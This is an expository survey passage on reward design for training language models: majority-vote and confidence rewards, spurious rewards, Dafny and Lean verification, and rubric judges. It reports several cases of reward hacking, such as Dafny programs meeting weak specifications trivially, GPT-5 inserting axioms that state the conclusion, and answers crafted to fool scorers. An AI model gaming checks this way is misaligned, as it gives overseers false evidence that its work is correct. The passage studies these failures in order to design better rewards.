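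Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement, for example by scoring how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one text fragment. These methods don't need final answers to compare, but He and colleagues show that they too sharpen the model's initial preferences.

### Rise, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. Training on the votes initially matched or beat training on the true answers on three maths contests. Then accuracy fell while the vote-based reward kept rising. The most stable settings delayed this collapse to about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

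Voting over more attempts made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the training data. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer faster.

Confidence rewards failed in stranger ways. One rewarded the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token solution scores 12% and a 40-token solution scores 1.5%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model began to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. With a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, performance declined slowly,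 as it did with majority voting.

To see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial top answer, whether right or wrong. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one.

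The timing of the collapse depends on the starting model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. A short run without labels can therefore be used to choose a model, with less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training.

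### Why larger sets of problems collapse

Over 600 training steps, majority voting was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The sharpening proof applies to one problem at a time, so it can't explain why the number of problems made a difference.

Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. In the extreme form of the collapse, a model gives the same answer to every problem, which earns it a perfect reward because all the votes agree. To show how this can start, Ding considers many problems with the same two possible answers, say 0 and 1. If a problem gets three votes and the policy answers 1 with probability p, the average push towards 1 is

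push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 the push is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. If half the problems are at 0.6 and half at 0.4, the pushes cancel out in any parameter that affects all the problems alike, such as a general preference for answering 1. Now suppose that, by chance, every problem leans slightly towards 1.

| Leaning of the two halves | Push on each half | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | +0.048 and −0.048 | 0 |
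| 0.62 and 0.42, after a tilt | +0.057 and −0.039 | +0.018 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | +0.072 and −0.072 | 0 |
| 0.92 and 0.12, after a tilt | +0.062 and −0.080 | −0.018 |

While the policy is less than about 79% sure of its answers, the tilt produces a push in the same direction and grows. Above that level, the push opposes the tilt, which shrinks.

So a race develops between the problems, which are becoming more certain, and the shared preference, which is growing. In a set of N problems, each one gets 1/N of the training, while the shared preference collects a push from all of them. A larger set therefore leaves the problems undecided for longer and gives the shared preference more time to take over. In Ding's simulations, the collapse begins when

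λ² × N × ln(F* / F) ≈ 2.6

Here λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, F is the size of the initial push, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. With a starting probability of 0.6 and λ arbitrarily set to 0.1, the limit is about 370 problems. Halving λ would raise the limit to about 1,500.

Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory could rank individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. With a bonus for varied answers, the network still collapsed, but in a different way.

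### Random rewards

An improvement during training does not prove that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, some of them deliberately useless, and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. It scored 49.4% before training.

| An attempt earns the reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
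| It matches the majority answer of the original model | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters as much gain as rewards based on true answers. The useless rewards almost never helped Llama models or OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, and sometimes made them worse. They also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. Its scores there changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

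Shao, Li and colleagues attribute part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as it reasons, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Every kind of useless reward raised the share with code to about 90% or more. At those accuracies, moving from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points, and even 100% would add less than 12. The increase in code therefore can't account for the whole 21-point gain unless the solutions with code also became more accurate.

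Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, and a later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, the rule that limits how much one step can change the policy. Suppose the rule stops a fragment's probability from rising above 1.2 times its old value. A fragment with a probability of 2% can reach only 2.4%. For a fragment at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so the rule never stops it from rising. Random rewards push fragments up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare fragments, so common habits grow stronger.

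*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, sets out two rival explanations. One is contamination, where the test questions were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Random rewards may therefore help the model recall solutions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the network involved in this recall, but it assumes that any question the model newly gets right was in that training data.

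The other explanation is that strong models from any family can gain from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether clipping provides a useful signal, and mentions experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't establish which explanation is right. Contamination has the most direct support, because only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test.

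Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains started from weak baselines, and that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without it. Shao, Li and colleagues themselves found that an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give Qwen2.5-Math-7B a high score before training.

Many studies of majority voting and confidence rewards relied on Qwen models. When Shao, Li and colleagues tried one majority-vote method on other model families, it often produced no gain. If a method works only on Qwen2.5-Math, it may be doing no more than rewards assigned by coin toss did.

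### When self-judgment adds ability

The best evidence that majority votes can do more than sharpen a model comes from He and colleagues' own appendix. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME for 100 passes, without the answers. The trained model was then right in 68.1% of single attempts, while the original model scored 50.8% when it took the most common answer from 1,024 attempts. A smaller model went from 37.3% by majority vote before training to 48.9% in single attempts afterward.

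If training had sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, its score could not have exceeded that of the original model's majority vote. For the score to go higher, some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right, which the proof assumes cannot happen. Training on one problem can cause this change on another. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Each time, its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Training on 32 problems whose majority votes were almost all wrong also raised scores on two contests.

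The votes may not explain the full improvement, because random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same AIME by about 10 points. The model may also have learned general habits, such as finishing its solutions in the expected format. Such habits would raise scores even when the training answers were wrong, but the gains from them can't continue indefinitely.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME with majority votes, and gave attempts that agreed with the majority a small bonus or penalty based on the model's confidence as it wrote. The average over four maths and science tests was about 2 points higher than with votes alone. The adjustment never exceeded 0.05, but it could matter a great deal when every attempt agreed, because the vote then gives no signal and dividing by the group's tiny standard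 deviation scales the adjustment up to full strength. Their strongest evidence came from another experiment, which gained 1.9 points by weighting solutions that an answer key had already confirmed.

A model is more likely to gain ability from judging itself when checking an answer is a different and easier task than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 takes some search, but checking that 2 × 3 + 7 = 13 is quick. He et al. had two small Qwen models solve these puzzles and then judge their own solutions, with the verdict as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

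A model has to be able to do the checking to learn from its own judgments. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts. The version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that small models mostly lacked a generation-verification gap.

In Countdown, simple arithmetic can show that a sum is wrong, however confident the model was. Written proofs have no such simple test, and a model checking its own proof may repeat the mistakes it made when writing it. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. The risk is even greater when a model scores its own essay or advice against a rubric, because even a careful check may leave room for disagreement.

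## Can formal checking reach beyond mathematics?

Software is the nearest case to mathematics. A proof can cover every input to a program, not just the few that a test runs. But someone first has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do.

In Lean, a developer can write a program and then prove a theorem about it with tactics. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, automate more of the work. With both, the developer writes conditions inside the program, and the verifier turns them into proof obligations, which are small logical claims that an automatic solver tries to prove.

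### Sorting a list

This Dafny program is meant to sort a list of whole numbers:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires the output `b` to be in order, so that no number is larger than one that comes after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. Since an empty list has no numbers out of order, the program meets the specification. A second clause rules it out:

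```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. For the input [3, 1, 3], the only output that satisfies both clauses is [1, 3, 3]. If the second clause required only the same length, the program could return [0, 0, 0]. If it required only the same set of values, the program could return [1, 3].

A real sorting program also needs proof annotations, which are hints for the verifier. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Its author adds a loop invariant, the condition that the output so far is in order and has the same elements as the part of the input already processed. The verifier checks that this is true before the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true. Once the loop has processed the whole input, the invariant is exactly what the specification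 requires.

Writing such annotations is slow. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Developers have therefore mostly verified critical components such as compilers and cryptography.

### Rewarding a model for verified programs

In an MIT thesis, Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny, using a reward that depended on weak specifications. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

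Tan then read solutions to five of the tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only a result of at least zero, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The sample is too small to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated a wider collection of 2,334 tasks, and Tan kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful and nontrivial specifications. On these, the same method's average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model, which could read the verifier's errors and make up to four attempts, went from solving 5.4% of the held-out tasks to 31.1%. It learned little about repairing its mistakes, since 87 of its 90 logged successes on these tasks came on the first attempt.

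Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give credit for partial proofs. The score starts with the share of the specification's obligations that the verifier can prove, weighted by kind. A program gains 2 points if it is fully verified, and loses 1 point if it changes the specification and 3 if it assumes something that needed proof. If the two sorting clauses were the only obligations, the scores would be as follows.

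| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Sorts the list, with a complete proof | 3 |
| Returns an empty list, so meets only the first clause | 0.5 |
| Deletes the second clause and returns an empty list | 0 at most |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes the result instead of proving it | −2 at most |

Partial credit lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare partial credit with other training on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs.

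| Training | Held-out programs written and verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% |

On SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on real changes to Python projects, the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. The scores are probably a little high, because Ma and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run using the same held-out tasks. The proofs also cover only small programs that model the required behaviour, not the projects' own code. When the model also had to fix the real code, the share of its fixes that passed the projects' tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

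Companies have also trained Lean provers for software. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, released in July 2026, is an open model that uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time. Mistral AI trained it with reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, it submits a proof or disproof, reads Lean's errors and tries again. In the other, it edits files and runs commands as a programmer would, and a version of SafeVerify checks the result. Leanstral solved 587 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at about $4 each, while Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 cost $300 or more per problem. In a test on 57 software repositories, Leanstral also found five previously unknown bugs.

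### Can models write the specification?

Ma and colleagues' check compares the submission with the specification provided, so it would detect that a model had deleted the second sorting clause, but not that the clause was missing from the start.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested whether models can write specifications themselves, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. In one of their examples, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the sorted list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The answer is 1, counting from zero. A specification that only requires the chosen position to contain 20 also accepts 3, which is wrong. One that requires each number to be larger than the one before it rejects this valid list because 20 repeats.

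The benchmark runs each specification on Codeforces' official tests and on inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. In results from May 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. Other leading models got 51% to 58%, and often wrote incorrect specifications for problems they could solve with correct code. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught.

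### A valid derivation about the wrong world

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that, in physics, even a faithful specification needs assumptions that suit the system under study, and that a proof assistant cannot check whether they do.

Their example defines a particle in Lean as a positive mass m and a velocity v, and its kinetic energy as ½mv². A short proof shows that the energy is never negative. The same proof would work if the definition wrongly used ⅓mv². It also remains valid for a particle moving at nearly the speed of light, where ½mv² is no longer a good description, so only measurements can show where the formula applies.

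Other mistakes leave out physical content, yet Lean still accepts the formalization. *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark for quantum mechanics, considers the claim that a particle accelerating steadily from rest travels a distance quadratic in time. If a formalization defines the distance that way, the proof is trivial. *FormalScience* (2026) found a translation that replaced a quantum state vector with a single complex number.

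Checking derivations is still worthwhile, because physicists make mistakes in them too. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) found that a widely cited 2006 paper about a theory with two Higgs fields gave a condition for stability that missed some edge cases. This may be the first significant error that formal verification has exposed in a research-level physics paper.

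### Contracts, tax forms and everyday arguments

Everyday arguments have no library like Mathlib to supply the definitions, so a model has to invent them. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems in English. The models wrote the premises as Lean axioms and tried to prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the files, but the answers were right only 85% to 87% of the time on one set of problems and 70% to 72% on the other. In many of the errors, the model answered "uncertain" when the conclusion could be proved or disproved.

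When the models had to finalize their translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added an axiom afterwards in 107 of 909 runs. More than half of these axioms stated the conclusion. Comparing the two files reveals the added axioms. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to spot because they were in the translation itself. In one case, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and a model judge missed the change.

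Error rates also depend on how researchers measure them. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) compares two earlier studies of GPT-4's translations from English into logic, which reported accuracies of about 52% and about 80%.

Contracts add a deeper problem, because a lawyer might accept a conclusion that does not strictly follow from the text. Suppose an agreement allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might say this forbids any use beyond the purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

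In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 such questions from real nondisclosure agreements using strict logic. In 89 cases, a conclusion originally labelled as implied or contradicted by the contract was neither. The two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels. Five models then translated the contracts into logic for an automatic solver, which gave the right answer 42% to 75% of the time. For two of the models, always choosing the most common answer would have done better. All five models scored higher when they judged the formulas themselves, but Wang and colleagues found that the models often did so by adding assumptions that were not in the contract.

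Tax forms are much closer to software, since each box comes with instructions for calculating it. For example, most US filers in 2025 could deduct up to $40,000 in state and local taxes. That limit fell by 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. At an income of $520,000, it was $34,000.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate such rules into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. They used Lean as an ordinary programming language and checked the code against completed tax returns. The models could use one set of returns to fix their code, and the final test used a separate set written by accountants.

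| Method | GPT-6, returns correct | Claude Opus 5.5, returns correct |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating each return directly, with web search | 66% | 64% |
| Translating the forms once | 95% | 52.5% |
| Revising the whole program after errors | 100% | 95% |
| Repairing the program box by box | 100% | 85% |

Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the tax returns used for testing. The code for the deduction limit uses adjusted gross income, while the law uses a modified version that can differ for people with income from abroad. The test would reveal the difference only if it included a return for such a person.

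### The dispute over specifications

Supporters of wider use argue that AI is making proofs and specifications easy enough to produce for everyday work. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviews de Moura, Lean's chief architect, about how AI is making formal verification practical and shifting software engineering from code to specifications. The interview also covers finance, chemistry, accounting and law.

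Strong evidence suggests that proofs are getting cheaper, including Leanstral's cost of $4 per problem. Specifications are also getting easier to produce where people can test them, as with tax forms.

Critics object that most valuable questions have no agreed specification. For instance, people may disagree about whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and making proofs easier to produce would not settle that. The contract study supports this objection, because even annotators trained in formal reasoning could not always agree on what a clause implied. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear which assumptions legal reasoning permits.

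A partial specification can still be useful. Amazon's cloud division has verified Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, without having to define everything that good software should do. Formalization can also reveal a hidden assumption. In the confidentiality example, a solver's failure to derive the conclusion could prompt the parties to write the purpose into the agreement.

These are good reasons to use formal tools, but the tools don't provide a complete training reward. A policy rewarded only for the part of a task that people can specify may neglect the rest, just as the empty-list program does. The critics are right about many open-ended questions. But the limit of formal checking depends on whether people can recognise a wrong specification, not simply on whether the subject is mathematics. A wrong specification is much easier to recognise with completed tax returns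 than with a disputed contract.

### Does practice with proofs improve other reasoning?

Training with formal verification could still help with questions that nobody can formalize if it taught a model to reason more carefully in general. The evidence for this is thin.

The clearest transfer is between formal languages. After Ma and colleagues trained a model on Dafny, the share of a set of Rust programs it verified in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training had included neither Rust nor Verus.

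Two systems use formal checks to train models on logic problems in ordinary language. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses Lean and reports higher accuracy on six logic benchmarks with three models. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) reports similar improvements with an automatic solver, but acknowledges that its tests mostly leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge. Better scores on such problems don't show that a model would give better medical or legal advice.

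Specializing in Lean can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on its ability to call ordinary software tools. The general model it came from scored 89.4%, but after training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, the prover scored close to zero. Training it on just 100 examples of searching Lean's library raised the score to 83.8%, so the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. The test measured tool use, however, so it is only weak evidence about reasoning.

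*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) offers more hopeful but indirect evidence. Six models trained on DeepSeek's step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic became better at working out whom a pronoun refers to. They scored 31% higher than the original models, partly because they followed instructions better, but still only just above chance. The training did not involve a proof assistant.

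None of these studies trains one copy of a model on Lean proofs and another copy on an equal amount of reasoning in ordinary language, then compares the two on questions from fields such as law or medicine.

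## Can self-critique and rubrics train models where no proof exists?

Most open-ended questions have no formal specification, but people can often write a rubric that lists some of what a good answer should contain. A judge model decides which criteria the policy's answer meets, and those verdicts determine the reward. The judge checks answers as Lean's kernel checks proofs, except that the judge can be wrong and the rubric can be incomplete.

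### Scoring a medical answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested this kind of training on medicine and science. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Four of the rubric's seven criteria are roughly as follows.

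| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | +5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | +5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | +4 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 |

The judge decides yes or no for each criterion, a format that Chen and colleagues call "atomic" in their survey. A program then adds the weights of the criteria that apply and divides the total by 14, the most points an answer can earn here, to get the reward.

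| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780 mEq, recommends 150 first and explains why | 14 | 1.00 |
| Recommends 150 first and explains why, but skips the formula | 9 | 0.64 |
| Calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it, with no warning | 4 | 0.29 |
| Only says to ask a specialist | 0 | 0 |

From here, training works as it does with a final-answer reward, which is a rubric with one criterion. These four rewards average 0.48, so training discourages the dangerous third answer, whose reward is below that. But if every other attempt in the group had only said to ask a specialist, the dangerous answer would have earned the highest reward, and training would have encouraged it. The penalty would have to be larger than 5 to prevent this. Choosing the weights therefore requires medical judgment, and a mistake in them can teach the policy something harmful even if the judge applies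 every criterion correctly.

In their runs, Gunjal and colleagues reworded each penalty as a merit, such as avoiding misinformation. If the weight stays the same, this raises every answer's score by the same amount, so the advantages within a group don't change. They also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall but makes the reward harder to inspect.

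### Where the criteria come from

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in this project. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. Both models had a reference answer for each question, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, which made 16 attempts at each question. GPT-4o-mini judged the attempts.

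The baseline for comparison was training on a judge's single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, which contains 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

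A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policy was trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge gives | HealthBench score without reference answers | HealthBench score with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| A plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A mark based on a rubric for that question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

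Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Physician-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, so model-written rubrics were about as useful when the model had a good reference answer to work from. Much of the expertise therefore came from the reference answers, which may not exist for new questions.

The details of the weighting mattered less. In another comparison, a full rubric gave 37.2% with or without penalties. Removing the labels that ranked the criteria by importance raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models struggle to write useful penalties because they would have to predict the policy's most common or serious mistakes.

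The model being trained can also write its own rubric. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list its criteria before answering. A separate verifier scores the answer against both the model's own list and a reference rubric. The model could exploit this by writing only a few easy criteria, so the reward includes a bonus that peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The model could still write ten easy criteria, which is one reason to keep the reference rubric.

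The method beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 3.87 points on three tests of following instructions. Some of that advantage came before reinforcement learning. On IFEval, one of the tests, the model already scored 61.0% after imitating examples from Google's Gemini, while the best model from ordinary rubric training scored 59.7% after finishing training. Just writing down the requirements before answering seems to help.

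### Judging answers in pairs

A judge that marks answers one at a time may give them all 8 out of 10, and then the policy learns nothing. The judge is more likely to separate two answers if it is asked which is better. But comparing every pair of 16 attempts takes 120 judgments, whereas marking them individually takes 16.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writing-Zero, a 2025 method, reduced the number of comparisons. It picks one attempt at random and compares the other 15 with it. If the judge only names a winner and the chosen attempt is the best, all the others lose and get the same reward. Having the judge also grade how much better the winner is reduces this problem.

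Open Rubric System, from Alibaba, uses graded verdicts and writes new criteria for every pair. The judge first lists how the two answers differ. Following a general guide called a meta-rubric, it then writes weighted criteria about those differences and scores each from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). A program averages the scores:

preference = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of weights)

Suppose one reply to a customer is slightly more complete than another but much colder in tone. If completeness has a weight of 3 and a verdict of +1, and warmth has a weight of 1 and a verdict of −2, the preference is (3 − 2) / 4 = +0.25. Programs separately check requirements such as length and format, and raise or lower the reward.

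The judge needs no training. Instead, Jia and colleagues improved the meta-rubric by testing edits and keeping those that led to judgments that best matched about 2,000 human preferences. On a separate set of Chinese-language preferences, the system agreed with people 82.3% of the time when it judged answers in pairs and 76.2% when it judged them one at a time.

They also trained the same policy with three different rewards. It averaged 68.4 on five tests with a conventional reward model, which gives each answer one number and no reasons. It averaged 69.4 with rubric marks for single answers and 71.3 with pairwise judging. Nearly three quarters of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges creative writing. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed, so the pairwise reward apparently improved the policy's critical judgment much more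 than its knowledge.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI built a form of self-critique into Kimi K2, its 2025 model. The same model wrote the answers and compared them:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learned to judge from collections of preferences between answers.
2. During training, it wrote several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. A critic, also K2, compared the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranked them. The ranking supplied the reward.
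4. K2 also attempted problems with checkable answers, and the results of those checks continually updated the critic.

Some of the rubrics described general qualities, such as clarity and staying on topic. Others banned tricks that might sway a judge, such as praising the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot AI's staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of prompt. The critic could weigh each criterion against its own judgment unless the criterion was mandatory.

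The last step gives K2 a source of outside evidence, unlike training on a model's confidence or majority vote. This step assumes that a critic that learns to recognise correct solutions will also get better at judging essays. K2's published scores reflect all of its training at once, so they don't test this assumption. Moonshot AI acknowledged that, as a side effect, the rubrics favoured decisive answers and penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong". K2 may therefore sound too certain about questions without clear answers.

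Moonshot AI extended the idea in its next version. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), judge models used rubrics to evaluate coding and search agents as well as conversation. Their finer judgments, such as whether a reply had the right level of detail, supplemented rewards from checkable results. The company used several alternative rubrics to make the policy less likely to exploit any one of them.

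*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tests more directly whether checkable results can improve a model's rubrics. A 4-billion-parameter policy splits a task into subtasks, writes a rubric for each, and scores its own work.

| Who writes and applies the rubrics | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The policy, with no training in writing rubrics | 72.3% |
| A much stronger Kimi model | 73.1% |
| The policy, after training its rubrics against verified results | 74.8% |

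Training the policy to write rubrics that only spread out the scores made the policy worse, probably because a wider spread doesn't mean that better attempts score higher. The gains are small, and a program could check the result of every task, so it is unclear whether the same training would improve a model's rubrics for essays or advice.

### Adding one criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to exploit the generation-verification gap in fiction and health advice. It uses no human labels and no judge stronger than the policy, though people still choose the criteria.

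The project first checked that the gap exists for stories. A small Qwen model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and picked one. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the picked stories to the model's ordinary ones more than half the time, even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

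During training, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. It compares all eight attempts at a prompt with one another on one criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. A story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71, for that criterion.

The method adds a new criterion to the reward every 100 steps because, in a preliminary test, models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it while the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, each of the four earlier ones counts for 1/8.

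Pairwise judging and introducing criteria gradually helped on different tests. This table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. FictionBench is a story-writing test judged by GPT-5.2.

| Training | Wins against the original model on FictionBench | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once, answers marked singly | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric at once, answers judged in pairs | 69.6% | – |
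| Criteria added gradually, answers marked singly | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers judged in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Pairwise judging mattered most for stories, and adding criteria gradually mattered most for health advice, possibly because a judge can check whether a single answer lists a drug's side effects but needs a comparison to say how good a plot is. The order of the criteria mattered less, since three random orders did at least as well on FictionBench as the original.

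Training continued to help after 1,000 steps, whereas gains from a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. The method also worked better with larger models. The trained model beat its original version 75.2% of the time at 14 billion parameters but only 54.6% at 0.6 billion, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' results for small models. Training did not make up for size, however. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to 27.9%.

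The main drawback is the number of judgments. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so judging every pair on all 13 health criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt. A tournament would require fewer comparisons.

### Giving the checkable criteria to a program

Even an open-ended answer often contains something a program can check. In the bicarbonate example, a program could compare the recommended dose with 150 mEq, and only the explanation would need a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits rubrics this way for models that answer questions about images. The method, from Huawei, is called RLR3.

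When a program can check a criterion, a language model finds the relevant value in the policy's answer and the program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reporting what the policy wrote. For the other criteria, a judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The judge sees a written reference but not the image, because it might work out the answer from the image and credit the policy for something the policy never said. In the data for training this judge, programs could check about 61% of the criteria.

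RLR3 also gives an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion, so minor merits can't make up for a serious failure. In the medical example, the dataset labels both the formula and the safe first dose as essential. The dangerous answer would get zero, but so would the answer that recommended the right dose and skipped the formula. A rule this strict depends on choosing the essential criteria carefully.

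Yu and colleagues tested the scoring on ordinary answers and on deliberately faulty ones. Some of the faulty answers contained reasoning about the problem but no final answer, and others were written to fool the scorer.

| Version of the scoring | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit when there is no final answer | Undeserved credit when the answer tries to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
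| Program check, correct value hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Program check, correct value visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

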